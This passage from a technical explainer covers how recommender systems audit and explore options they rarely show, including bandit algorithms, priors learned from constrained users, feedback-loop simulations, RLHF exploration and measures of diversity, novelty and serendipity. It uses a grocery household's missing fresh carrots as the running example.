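All the evidence in the bottom row comes from the town, although the row seems to cover everyone. Dividing by all 1,000 displays would give 0.20, even with the correct propensity of 0.04, because it would count the villages as places where nobody wants carrots. An average like this is especially likely to hide constrained users.

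The auditor also has to decide when an option counts as shown, which depends on its position in a list, its price and its pack size. In their simulation, Chaney and colleagues weight the item in position $n$ by $n^{-0.8}$ to approximate real click data, so the tenth item gets about 16% of the weight of the first. If the app has only ever offered carrots in a five-kilo sack, the log holds no evidence about whether people would choose a small bag.

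A recommender's estimate of its own uncertainty is useful for finding neglected items but may be less so for finding neglected people. Su and colleagues measured how uncertain their short-video system was about different predictions. Uncertainty fell as videos got older (rank correlation −0.35) and more popular (−0.26), on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no consistent relationship. Its correlation with how active a user had been was only 0.02. A household with two years of orders may look well understood even if its orders show only which tins it prefers. Calculating the standard error for each option within each group is safer than relying on the recommender's estimate.

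Analysts often limit how much any one display can count, which makes estimates steadier but can hide how little data supports them. A Spotify team did this in *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025) when it used a week of logs to compare ways of arranging the home page. If the analyst in the carrot example caps the weight at 10 instead of 50, the estimate drops from 0.40 to 0.08, which is far too low, but it looks precise because the standard error also drops, from 0.14 to about 0.03. Caps distort the estimates for rarely shown options the most, so an audit should report results with and without caps.

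The last check is to compare estimates from the ordinary log with results from a small share of traffic where the system picks options at random. If the log estimate is that 40% of people would buy carrots, but only 25% do in the random displays, and the gap is larger than chance would explain, the recorded propensities may be wrong, or staff may have been promoting carrots to keen cooks for reasons the log doesn't include.

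Random traffic is an inefficient way to learn about a large catalogue. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) simulated 10,000 options and estimated the value of a rule that recommends the ten best. A log of 1,000 displays concentrated on ten options with high predicted rewards gave as accurate an estimate as a uniformly random log of 100,000. This is unsurprising because 1,000 random displays would include only about one of the ten best options. But the concentrated log had no chance of showing the other 9,990. Douglas and colleagues also prove that uniform randomisation gives the best protection against the worst case when we know nothing about the rewards or the rule to be tested. An app in a village where it has never shown fresh food is much closer to that situation.

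### Datasets with randomly shown items

A few public datasets let researchers outside the companies make the comparison with random traffic. In Yahoo! R3, 15,400 users gave about 312,000 ratings during normal use of a service with 1,000 items, and 5,400 users also rated ten items picked at random. In the smaller Coat dataset, 290 people each rated 24 items they had selected themselves and 16 chosen at random. Researchers can train a model on the ratings of self-selected items and test it on the ratings of randomly chosen ones. A model that does well on the former but badly on the latter has learned what people select, which is only part of what they like.

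*KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes both datasets and adds a much larger one from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users. For about two weeks in 2022, each time the app produced a list of recommendations, there was a fixed probability that it would replace one video with another drawn at random. The published data cover 27,285 users and nearly 1.2 million replacements, with twelve kinds of response, including likes and viewing time. Unlike ratings from volunteers, these data show how people respond during ordinary scrolling.

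The random videos still leave large gaps. They came from a pool of 7,583, while the ordinary log contains about 32 million. Each user saw about 43 random videos on average, so the data are better for learning how a video does across many people than for finding out what one person would like. Gao and colleagues began with over 200,000 users and dropped everyone who saw fewer than ten random videos, which probably removed many light users. They also withheld the replacement probability for commercial reasons and inserted the videos without users knowing. Randomising within a catalogue also can't show whether people would choose something the catalogue lacks. For example, a grocery app that randomised which products it displayed wouldn't learn whether villagers would buy carrots that the depot doesn't stock.

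### Simulated feedback loops and live tests

An audit describes the log at one moment, but the system keeps retraining on the data it collects. Simulations are useful here because the experimenter knows the preferences that the recommender has to estimate. Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 people with fixed tastes and added ten new items at every step. They compared four ordinary recommenders, based on popularity, item attributes, friends' choices and patterns across users, with a random one and an ideal one that had access to everyone's tastes. Each recommender trained either once or at every step, and they averaged the results over ten runs.

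Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two people's choices had become by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one had consumed, then comparing the result with that of an ideal recommender. After a single round of training, users became slightly more alike than they would have under the ideal recommender, then recovered. With repeated training, this gap kept growing under every recommender except the random one, without a matching gain in how much people liked what they got. In a preliminary test, weighting the data to correct for the feedback loop made users less alike and more satisfied. Chaney and colleagues also warn that testing a new recommender on an old one's log favours designs similar to the old one, so a grocery app that tests a replacement this way may conclude that its existing system is the right one.

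*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) assumes that exposure alters what people like. Its simulated user saw 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Clicking an item usually moved her interest in it one way, and ignoring it moved her interest by the same amount the other way. The researchers compared five recommenders, including Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm that mixes in some exploration. All except the random one soon narrowed both what the user saw and what interested her most to about five items. Random recommendations also changed her interests, but much more slowly.

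When Jiang and colleagues added a small amount of noise to a recommender that knew the user's interests exactly, those interests drifted faster, because the noise helped the recommender find items whose appeal grew quickest with exposure. Larger amounts slowed the drift. The best remedies were continuous random exploration and a catalogue that kept growing, so that no item had to appear indefinitely. But Jiang and colleagues built unlimited drift into the model, and they acknowledge that nobody can observe real interests directly.

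Whether the loop narrows consumption can also depend on the comparison. In earlier simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, individual variety grew. But when they tracked people over time while holding their reliance on recommendations fixed, individual variety declined under every recommender, for both shopping and music.

Tests on live systems give better evidence that blind spots matter. Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users of a large short-video platform for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users, predicted by a model of survey answers, fell relative to a control group, and the gap widened over time.

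A short-video platform's campaign to get people to go to bed unintentionally provided a more direct test, which Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform gave a ranking boost between 1 and 5 a.m. to videos of celebrities urging viewers to rest. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

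Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it collected too little evidence to correct its estimate, and small signals may not have been enough to trigger an update. The campaign supplied the missing evidence, and the system kept recommending related videos afterwards. Because users were assigned at random, the study is good evidence that the campaign increased use. The explanation is less certain, though changes in what the feed showed after the campaign support it. The increase also doesn't show that users were better off.

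### Why matching a person's history keeps its gaps

Calibration, a popular way to make recommendations reflect a person's range of interests more fairly, can preserve the gaps an audit finds. Steck (2018), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, imagines someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. A recommender that knows nothing else is most accurate when it always predicts romance, which is right 70% of the time. Predicting each genre in proportion to her viewing would be right only 58% of the time. Optimising for accuracy can therefore remove action films altogether, while calibration aims for about seven romances and three action films in every ten recommendations, which leaves little or no room for genres she hasn't watched.

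Steck measures the mismatch between past and recommended proportions with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$C(p,q) = \sum_g p(g)\,\log\frac{p(g)}{q(g)}$$

Here $p(g)$ is the share of genre $g$ in the person's history and $q(g)$ its share in the recommendations. (Steck adjusts $q$ slightly to avoid division by zero.) A genre she has never watched has $p(g) = 0$, so leaving it out adds no penalty, while including it raises the penalty by taking space from genres she has watched. For the household, tinned vegetables have a share of 1 and fresh ones 0. A list of only tins has a penalty of 0, and replacing two of ten tins with fresh vegetables raises it to about 0.22. The method would keep some fresh vegetables in the list for a household that occasionally bought them, but it treats a household that never had the chance to buy them as though it had chosen not to. A later survey,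 also called *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), notes that calibration can reduce variety for someone whose history covers a single theme.

History may not even be the best target for people with more choice. The Spotify team compared targets based on the last 7 or 90 days of listening with a system that learned what mix of music and podcasts suited each occasion. The learned mix was more accurate overall and placed podcasts better, with no clear difference for music.

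Steck recognised that calibration would not help people escape a filter bubble, in which a system keeps showing them more of the same. He suggested mixing the person's history with a broader distribution $p_0$ that gives every genre some share:

$$\bar p(g) = \beta\, p_0(g) + (1-\beta)\, p(g)$$

If $\beta$ is 0.2 and $p_0$ divides the space equally between tinned and fresh vegetables, fresh ones get a tenth of the list. Steck also suggests using the average across all users for $p_0$, but that would give fresh vegetables very little space if most customers lived where the app didn't deliver them. Even a guaranteed slot doesn't create overlap within a category, because Steck's method always adds whichever item scores best. The same bag of carrots could fill the slot every week while the spinach stayed at a propensity of zero.

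## Choosing an exploration rule: bandit algorithms

When an audit finds options that a system almost never shows, the system needs a rule for how often to show them in place of the current favourite. The standard rules come from the study of bandits, models of repeated choice in which an algorithm observes only the reward of the option it picked. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", whose payouts a gambler can learn only by playing. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the original application as medical trials, where doctors want to learn which treatment works while harming as few patients as possible.

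Suppose the grocery app has one free slot on the household's home screen and three candidates for it. Over two years, the app has shown tinned sweetcorn (option A) 200 times, and the household has bought it 60 times. It has shown frozen peas (option B) 4 times, and the household has bought them once. It has never shown fresh carrots (option C).

### Regret and the greedy rule

Regret is the reward an algorithm has lost by not choosing the best option from the start. If $\mu(a)$ is the true average reward of option $a$, $\mu^*$ is the highest of these averages and $a_t$ is the option shown at display $t$, then regret after $T$ displays is

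$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

Suppose the household's true purchase rates are 30% for A, 25% for B and 40% for C. Always showing carrots would have produced 0.40 × 204, or 81.6, purchases on average, while the app's choices produced 61. The difference, 20.6 purchases, is the app's regret. Nobody can calculate regret for a real household, because that requires the true rates, but researchers can use it to compare rules in theory and in simulations.

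The greedy rule always shows the option with the best average so far. Here that is A, with 0.30 against B's 0.25, since C has no average yet. Each further display of A loses 0.10 purchases, so the app loses another 100 over the next 1,000 displays and keeps losing them at the same rate. Trying each option once would not fix this. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) points out that the best option may do badly on its first trial and never get a second. Early successes can also keep the rule on a worse option. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) simulates three options with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, each with a starting estimate of 0.5. If the worst one succeeds on its first two trials, its estimate rises above 0.5 and the greedy rule keeps choosing it.

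### Epsilon-greedy

The simplest repair is to pick at random some of the time. Epsilon-greedy shows the current favourite with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise draws one of the $K$ options by lottery. In the form that *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) gives, the probability of showing option $i$ is

$$p_i = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K & \text{if } i \text{ has the highest average} \\ \varepsilon/K & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

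With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the app shows A about 93% of the time and B and C one time in 30 each. Once it has identified carrots as the best seller, it still uses a fifteenth of its displays for the other two, and so loses about 8 purchases per 1,000 displays. That loss is far smaller than 100, but it also continues indefinitely.

One option is to let $\varepsilon$ shrink over time. Slivkins describes a schedule in which $\varepsilon$ falls roughly as the inverse cube root of the number of displays, which keeps regret to the order of $T^{2/3}$. But *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* cites an earlier empirical study that found no practical advantage in such schedules. Keeping $\varepsilon$ constant can also help a constrained user, because an app that has stopped experimenting won't detect the change if the local depot starts to stock better carrots in the third year.

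### Upper confidence bounds

Epsilon-greedy takes no account of how much the app already knows about each option. UCB1, the best-known rule based on upper confidence bounds, scores each option by its average plus a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\text{UCB}_t(a) = \bar\mu_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_t(a)}}$$

Here $\bar\mu_t(a)$ is the option's average reward so far, $n_t(a)$ is how often the app has shown it, and $t$ is the total number of displays. After 204 displays, A scores 0.30 + 0.23 = 0.53 and B scores 0.25 + 1.63 = 1.88. These scores are optimistic bounds rather than predictions, so they can exceed 1, the highest possible purchase rate. B's bound is higher because four displays give so little information. UCB1 tries every option once before it compares scores, so it shows C first. If the household ignored the carrots each time, the app would show them four times before moving on to the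 peas.

UCB1 limits displays of poor options because it shows an option only while its score is at least as high as the best option's, and each display shrinks that option's bonus. Slivkins shows that, with very high probability, an option whose rate is $\Delta$ below the best gets at most about $8\ln T/\Delta^2$ displays in $T$ rounds. Whatever the true rates are, regret grows no faster than about $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that would mean about 1,000 lost purchases in a million displays, compared with 10,000 for the shrinking version of epsilon-greedy.

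A single household sees about 100 displays a year, far too few to benefit much from these guarantees. Peas fall short of carrots by 0.15, so over 10,000 displays the bound would allow UCB1 to show peas about 3,300 times. In practice it would probably show them less often, but if peas kept selling a quarter of the time, the app would still show them roughly 130 more times before returning to sweetcorn.

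### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, shows each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. For purchases, it works like this:

1. For each option, keep a Beta distribution, which says how plausible each possible purchase rate is. With a uniform prior, meaning that every rate is equally plausible at first, the distribution starts as Beta(1,1).
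2. Draw one random rate from each distribution.
3. Show the option with the highest draw.
4. Add 1 to that option's first number if the household buys it, or to its second if it does not.

The household's record therefore gives Beta(61,141) for A, Beta(2,4) for B and Beta(1,1) for C. Draws for A nearly always fall between 0.24 and 0.37, while those for C can fall anywhere from 0 to 1.

| Option | Shown | Bought | Average | UCB1 score | Thompson distribution | Chance that Thompson sampling shows it next |
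|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, tinned sweetcorn | 200 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.53 | Beta(61,141) | 14.6% |
| B, frozen peas | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.88 | Beta(2,4) | 24.6% |
| C, fresh carrots | 0 | 0 | None | Shown first | Beta(1,1) | 60.8% |

Thompson sampling explores less as evidence accumulates. If the household turned down carrots ten times in a row, C's distribution would be Beta(1,11), and it would beat A in only about 2% of draws. Thompson sampling also wastes fewer trials than epsilon-greedy. In one of Russo and colleagues' examples, the first option has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, the second in 400 of 1,000, and the third has an estimated success rate of 0.4 from only a few trials. Epsilon-greedy tests the second and third equally often. Thompson sampling picks the third 18% of the time and almost never picks the second, because the second has almost no chance of being the best.

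### A prior learned from constrained people

Because one household generates so little data, operators usually start from what similar people have done. In a Thompson sampler, that information goes into the prior. Suppose the app finds that other households in the same villages bought carrots about 5% of the time. It gives C the prior Beta(2,38), the same distribution it would have reached from Beta(1,1) if this household had bought carrots once in 38 displays. But the neighbours bought so few carrots because the depot could rarely supply any.

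C now beats A in about 5 draws per 100,000. At 100 displays a year, carrots would take more than two centuries on average to appear, and longer still because they must also beat the peas. Although the app uses a respected exploration algorithm, in practice it explores nothing beyond the peas for this household, because its prior was fitted to constrained people who lacked carrots. Basic UCB1 would still show C next, because it doesn't use a prior.

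*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) warns that it can be misleading to assume data will eventually correct a bad prior. If the prior stops the app from collecting data on carrots, there will be no data to correct it. The standard guarantees don't cover this case, since *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) notes that they assume diffuse priors, which ensure that every option gets enough trials.

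Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, worked out how much a poor prior can increase regret in a simple case with two options and two possible accounts of the rewards. If the prior gives the true account a small probability $p$, worst-case regret over $T$ rounds grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T/p}$, so lowering $p$ from 1/2 to 1/200 makes it ten times as large. They suggest that Thompson sampling may explore too little in general.

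*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) shows that using the wrong prior adds a loss of at most $2H^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV} \cdot B$ over $H$ rounds. Here TV measures how far the wrong prior is from the right one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $B$ is the largest possible gap between two options' average rewards. The loss can never exceed $HB$ anyway, so for 200 displays ($H = 200$) the limit is informative only if TV is below 0.0025, which requires a prior that is very nearly right.

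An algorithm can also go wrong because none of its candidate models is true. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) classifies how Thompson sampling behaves in this situation when there are two options. In the "self-confirming" case, it eventually settles on one option permanently, and which one depends on chance. If it settles on the worse option, it loses reward indefinitely, even though its beliefs seem to fit the data it collects.

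### Wider priors and minimum exposure

A designer could return C to the uniform prior, but that discards any information the neighbours' purchases might provide. The app could instead allow for the chance that the neighbours are a poor guide by giving 90% weight to Beta(2,38) and 10% to the uniform prior. It would then show carrots about 6% of the time at first, or six times a year. But three refusals in a row would cut the figure to about 0.5%, even if the household refused only because the carrots came in a five-kilo sack.

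A minimum exposure rule is harder to defeat. The app reserves, say, 2% of displays for each option, whatever its prior or record. Carrots then appear about twice a year, and their propensity never reaches zero. If the household really would buy carrots only 5% of the time, showing them in place of sweetcorn loses one purchase in 200 displays. As with a constant $\varepsilon$, the losses never end, and with thousands of products the minimums would use up every display. The rule suits a short list of options that an audit has found missing, or categories such as fresh vegetables.

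The app could also correct the prior by fitting it only to households that could buy carrots at an ordinary price. This seems the best remedy where such households exist and resemble the others. The app would need records of stock and price, which a purchase log lacks.

None of these remedies helps if carrots are still too expensive, because the household will turn them down each time the algorithm shows them, and the algorithm will count each refusal as more evidence that the household doesn't want them.

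### The neural linear bandit

Separate counts for every pair of person and product are impractical on a platform with billions of videos. Su and colleagues used a neural linear bandit, which adds Thompson sampling to an existing neural network. The network already turns a user $u$ and a video $a$ into a list of numbers, $\phi(u,a)$. The bandit treats the expected reward as a weighted sum of these numbers and calculates how uncertain each prediction is:

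$$\Sigma_t = \epsilon I + \sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\phi_\tau\phi_\tau^{\top}, \qquad \text{score}(u,a) \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\phi^{\top}\hat\beta_t,\; \sigma^2\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma_t^{-1}\phi\right)$$

Here $\hat\beta_t$ holds the estimated weights, $\sigma^2$ sets the expected amount of noise, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that keeps the calculation stable. The matrix $\Sigma_t$ accumulates the combinations of features that the system has seen. If A, B and C each had a feature of their own, the variance would be about $\sigma^2/200$ for A, $\sigma^2/4$ for B and very large for C. With shared features, evidence about one item reduces uncertainty about others that the network represents as similar. This is efficient, but it could make the system overconfident about carrots if the network represents them as similar to tinned ones.

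For each candidate video, the system draws a random score from this distribution instead of using its best prediction, then ranks the videos by these scores. To save computation, Su and colleagues inverted the matrix once per training run and took the average prediction from the existing network. They set $\sigma^2$ so that the uncertainty roughly matched the disagreement among five separately trained models.

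Su and colleagues tested the method for six weeks on a large short-video platform, with 0.3% of traffic in the exploring group and the same share in the control group. Users in the exploring group responded positively to 1.25% more topics, which would be half a topic more for someone who had liked videos on 40 topics. Su and colleagues give no confidence interval for this figure. Positive responses to recently published videos rose by between 1.2% and 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose. Su and colleagues conjecture that people found new interests, but also suggest that people on this platform simply prefer fresh videos.

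The trial is good evidence that a Thompson sampler can run in a large commercial system without driving users away. It is weaker evidence that one can expand users' options. The bandit only reordered the hundreds of candidates nominated by earlier stages, so it could not show a video that those stages had left out. It also focused on videos with uncertain predictions rather than on users with narrow records. In the team's separate experiments, exploration helped more videos find an audience. The method is closer to item exploration than to the user exploration that the household needs.

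### When the person is also learning

Standard bandit algorithms assume that a person's choices reflect what they like, with some noise. But someone who has never cooked fresh carrots doesn't yet know how much they would like cooking with them, so their choices can't show it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person who is still learning what they like. In each round, the person asks for an option, a robot decides which option to provide, and the person experiences the result. The robot sees the requests but never how much the person enjoys the results.

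If people already know what they like and only occasionally ask for the wrong thing, the robot can provide whatever they have asked for most often, and it will make only a limited number of mistakes, however long the process runs. If they are still learning what they like, the same policy can fail permanently. Suppose the household tries carrots once, burns them and goes back to sweetcorn. The robot sees mostly requests for sweetcorn and provides it. The household then learns nothing more about carrots and keeps asking for sweetcorn, which confirms the robot's conclusion.

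Chan and colleagues prove that a schedule can prevent this. The robot provides every option repeatedly, at ever longer intervals, and otherwise gives the person whatever they have requested most. As long as people most often request the option that has been best for them so far, the robot and the person will eventually settle on the option that is best. This is a minimum exposure rule with a slowly falling floor, except that the person experiences each option, which a slot on a screen may not ensure. Households would not tolerate an app that replaced the tins they ordered with carrots, so in practice the schedule would have to consist of offers or free samples.

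In further simulations with four options and 50 rounds, a robot that assumed the person already knew their own tastes did worse than no robot for most of the learning strategies tested. One simulated learner usually chose the option that had done best so far and occasionally chose at random. Over the 50 rounds, a robot that modelled this strategy correctly increased the learner's reward by 2.13 units, while one that assumed the learner already knew their tastes reduced it by 3.95. Robots that assumed the wrong learning strategy sometimes reduced the reward too.

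The learners that did best alone were not always the easiest to help. One strategy is to repeat a choice after a success and switch at random after a failure. A learner using it alone keeps performing poorly however long it continues. But the robot can infer from each request how the last trial went, and with the right robot the pair does as well as the best possible learner. A household that says "those were awful" after a bad meal gives similarly useful information, even if it has no idea what to try next. All of these learners were simulated and had fixed tastes to discover, and nobody knows which strategy, if any, real shoppers follow.

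### When tastes respond to what is shown

If exposure forms preferences, there may be no fixed rate for the app to learn. Agarwal and Brown (2023), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, study a recommender that shows a menu of $k$ items from a catalogue of $n$. The person picks item $i$ from menu $K_t$ with probability

$$p_t(i) = \frac{f_i(v_t)}{\sum_{j\in K_t} f_j(v_t)},$$

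where $v_t$ records the share of past choices that went to each item and $f_i$ turns that history into a score. Earlier choices gradually count for less. Their previous paper, *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (2022), gave every past choice equal weight.

For example, suppose an item's score is 0.1 plus 0.9 times its share of the household's past choices, and that each choice counts for 10% less every time the household makes another. If the household has only ever bought sweetcorn, sweetcorn scores 1 and carrots score 0.1, so the household picks carrots from a menu of the two about 9% of the time. The app then offers only peas and carrots on the next ten menus, and the household buys about equal amounts of each. When sweetcorn returns, the household picks carrots over it nearly half the time. In this model, withholding sweetcorn was enough to change the household's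 preferences, so the household may not have discovered anything about carrots that was already true.

Agarwal and Brown measure regret against a set of achievable mixes of choices, rather than against the best item every time, because the recommender can't make anyone always choose the best item. If the household liked everything equally, it would pick an item that appeared on every two-item menu only half the time. The cautious version of the set includes only mixes that the recommender could produce whatever the person had chosen before. They give an algorithm whose average regret against this set shrinks towards zero, provided that tastes change slowly and smoothly. If liking also grows roughly in proportion to familiarity and recent choices count for more than older ones, the recommender can compete with almost any mix.

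That second result benefits the operator but may not benefit the household. The rewards in the model go to the recommender and could be purchases or advertising revenue. Low regret then means that the system has steered people towards whatever mix earns the most. Bandit algorithms provide no way to determine whose ratings should count instead. The simulations by Jiang and colleagues also showed that Thompson sampling is not an automatic safeguard.

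### Exploration in feedback for language models

Language models also learn from people's choices, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers with high predicted rewards. The usual prediction formula is the choice model from the peanut example, with two options and $\beta$ set to 1. The same problem arises because people can only compare answers that the model has produced. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that offline RLHF, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, can't adapt its exploration to the enormous space of possible answers and so uses expensive human feedback inefficiently.

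Recent methods adapt the bandit rules to this setting. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration* builds on optimism, the principle behind UCB1. The adaptation isn't simple, because a comparison reveals only the difference between two rewards, not the size of either. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a family of methods that add a bonus $\alpha G(\pi)$ to the training objective, where $G(\pi)$ rewards a model $\pi$ for exploring and $\alpha$ sets the bonus's weight. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead explores at random, as Thompson sampling does, and uses methods from experimental design to choose the most informative comparisons.

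Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report the largest gains, in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, updating it after every batch of 64 comparisons. Their algorithm estimates how uncertain the reward model is and uses this to choose which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. They expect it to match offline RLHF trained on a billion comparisons with only a million, but that thousandfold gain is an extrapolation. The measured tenfold gain comes only partly from exploration, because the algorithm also updates continuously and slightly changes the training signal to stop performance from collapsing.

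A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback made the comparisons in this experiment, in place of people. It is more complex than the model being trained, which makes the test harder, but its preferences are fixed. The experiment therefore leaves out people learning what they like, as in Chan and colleagues' simulation, or coming to like a style of answer through repetition, as Agarwal and Brown's model allows. It shows how quickly an algorithm can learn stable preferences, but doesn't test what happens when the answers change the people who judge them.

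When generating answers to compare, Asghari and colleagues also limited the model to the five most likely options for each token (a word or part of a word). Any answer that required a less likely token had a propensity of zero, like the carrots, until training changed the model's probabilities.

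## Choosing what to add: diversity, novelty and serendipity

A bandit algorithm divides screen space among options already on its list, so someone has to decide what goes on the list. The household would have no interest in most of the thousands of products it has never bought. Recommender-system researchers usually judge candidates by diversity, novelty and serendipity. Papers use these words inconsistently, but the formulas for the three give high scores to quite different products.

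### Three measures

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, give a formula for each. Diversity is a property of a whole list $A$. It is one minus the average similarity of all pairs of items on the list:

$$\text{Diversity}(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{|A|(|A|-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \text{sim}(i,j)$$

Here $\text{sim}(i,j)$ is 1 if two items belong to the same topic and 0 otherwise. If the app shows the household ten kinds of tinned vegetables, every pair shares a topic and the diversity is 0. If fresh carrots and spinach replace two of the tins, 58 of the 90 ordered pairs still share a topic, and diversity rises to 0.36. Two brands of bleach would raise it by the same amount, because the formula doesn't include what the household wants or what it has bought before.

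Novelty measures how obscure an item is among all users. Chen and colleagues use its self-information:

$$I(a) = -\log \frac{\text{number of users who consumed } a}{\text{number of users}}$$

Fresh carrots that half of all customers buy have a novelty of 0.69, using natural logarithms, while tinned artichoke hearts bought by one customer in a thousand have a novelty of 6.9. The measure therefore scores the artichoke hearts higher, even for a household that has bought only tinned food. It suits item exploration better than user exploration.

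Serendipity depends on the person's history and on her response. An item $a$ scores $S(a) = 1$ if she liked it and its topic is absent from her history, and 0 otherwise. The list's score is the average:

$$\text{Serendipity}(A) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} S(a)$$

If the household buys the carrots but not the spinach, the list of ten scores 0.1. A list with artichoke hearts in place of the carrots would score 0, since they are another tinned vegetable. This measure is the closest of the three to what the household needs, but it counts interests that are new to the recommender, which may not be new to the person. Bleach would also score if the household bought it, although it has presumably been buying bleach elsewhere for years.

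### Diversifying a list

A recommender that scores products one at a time often fills a screen with near-duplicates, because whatever makes one tin score well makes the next one score well too. Maximal marginal relevance, a standard remedy, builds the list one product at a time. At each step it adds the candidate $i$ with the highest value of

$$\lambda\,\text{rel}(i) - (1-\lambda)\max_{j \in L}\text{sim}(i,j),$$

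where $L$ is the list so far, $\text{rel}(i)$ is the predicted relevance of $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how much relevance counts. Similarity can now take any value from 0 to 1.

Suppose tinned sweetcorn is already on the list. The app predicts that the household would buy tinned peas 28% of the time and fresh carrots 10% of the time. The peas have a similarity of 0.9 to the sweetcorn, and the carrots 0.2. With $\lambda$ at 0.9, the peas score 0.16 and the carrots 0.07. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the peas score −0.31 and the carrots −0.05, so the carrots rank higher. But at that setting, bleach with a predicted purchase rate of 2% and no similarity to sweetcorn would score 0.01, which is higher than both.

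A determinantal point process scores whole sets of products. It gives each set a probability proportional to the determinant of a matrix whose entry for products $i$ and $j$ is $q_i q_j s_{ij}$, where $q$ is a product's quality and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of the two. For a pair of products this comes to

$$P(\{i,j\}) \propto q_i^2\, q_j^2\,(1 - s_{ij}^2).$$

One can picture each product as an arrow whose length is its quality. The determinant for two products is the square of the area their arrows span, which is small when the arrows point in almost the same direction. If predicted purchase rates serve as quality and sweetcorn's rate is 30%, quality alone would make sweetcorn with tinned peas about eight times as likely as sweetcorn with carrots. The similarity term cuts this to about 1.6 times. If sweetcorn and tinned peas had a similarity of 0.95, sweetcorn with carrots would be the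 more likely pair.

Both methods depend on predicted relevance. If the app's estimate for carrots is near zero because nobody nearby could buy them, any set that includes carrots has a determinant near zero, and maximal marginal relevance gives them no advantage over bleach. Neither method uses the household's history (calibration does, but only to reproduce it), so a varied list may contain only things the household already buys.

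### Random variety and rewarded discovery

Chen and colleagues tested whether it matters how a recommender becomes more diverse. Their baseline used reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. For each user, it assigned a probability to each of 10 million items. They then changed what the training rewarded.

One change, entropy regularisation, adds a bonus for spreading the probability widely:

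$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) + \alpha \sum_{s} H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)), \qquad H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected reward of the recommendation policy $\pi$, $s$ is the user's situation, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus depends on the entropy $H$, not on whether users like the recommendations. $H$ is highest when every item is equally likely, so a larger $\alpha$ pushes the recommender towards choosing at random.

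The other change, which they call intrinsic motivation, multiplies the reward by a constant $c$ when a recommendation uncovers an interest that the system did not know about:

$$R = \begin{cases} c\,R^e & \text{if the item's topic is absent from the user's recent history} \\ R^e & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$R^e$ is the ordinary reward, and the live tests used $c = 4$. In the grocery app, a bag of carrots that the household liked would count four times as much as an equally welcome tin. A bag the household ignored would have a reward of zero, so multiplying it by four would add nothing. A fixed bonus for surprise, by contrast, would apply whenever the app showed the carrots, even if the household ignored them.

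In a third version, Chen and colleagues kept the multiplier and marked each item in a user's history that had been both new and liked, so that the system could respond to those discoveries. They trained each version three times, on nearly a billion user histories each time, and tested it on held-out histories.

| Training | Accuracy | Topic diversity | Item novelty | Topic serendipity | Enjoyment in live tests |
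|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.070 | 0.784 | −10.16 | 0.037 | Comparison group |
| Entropy, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.064 | 0.817 | −9.61 | 0.038 | No significant gain |
| Entropy, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.053 | 0.861 | −9.13 | 0.033 | No significant gain |
| Entropy, $\alpha = 10$ | 0.033 | 0.909 | −8.65 | 0.021 | Not reported |
| Reward multiplier | 0.063 | 0.860 | −10.25 | 0.044 | Improved |
| Multiplier and markers | 0.063 | 0.859 | −10.20 | 0.046 | Improved further |

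Accuracy here is higher when the items the user went on to choose are near the top of a list of 50. The novelty scores are negative because they leave out a constant, but a higher score still means more obscure items.

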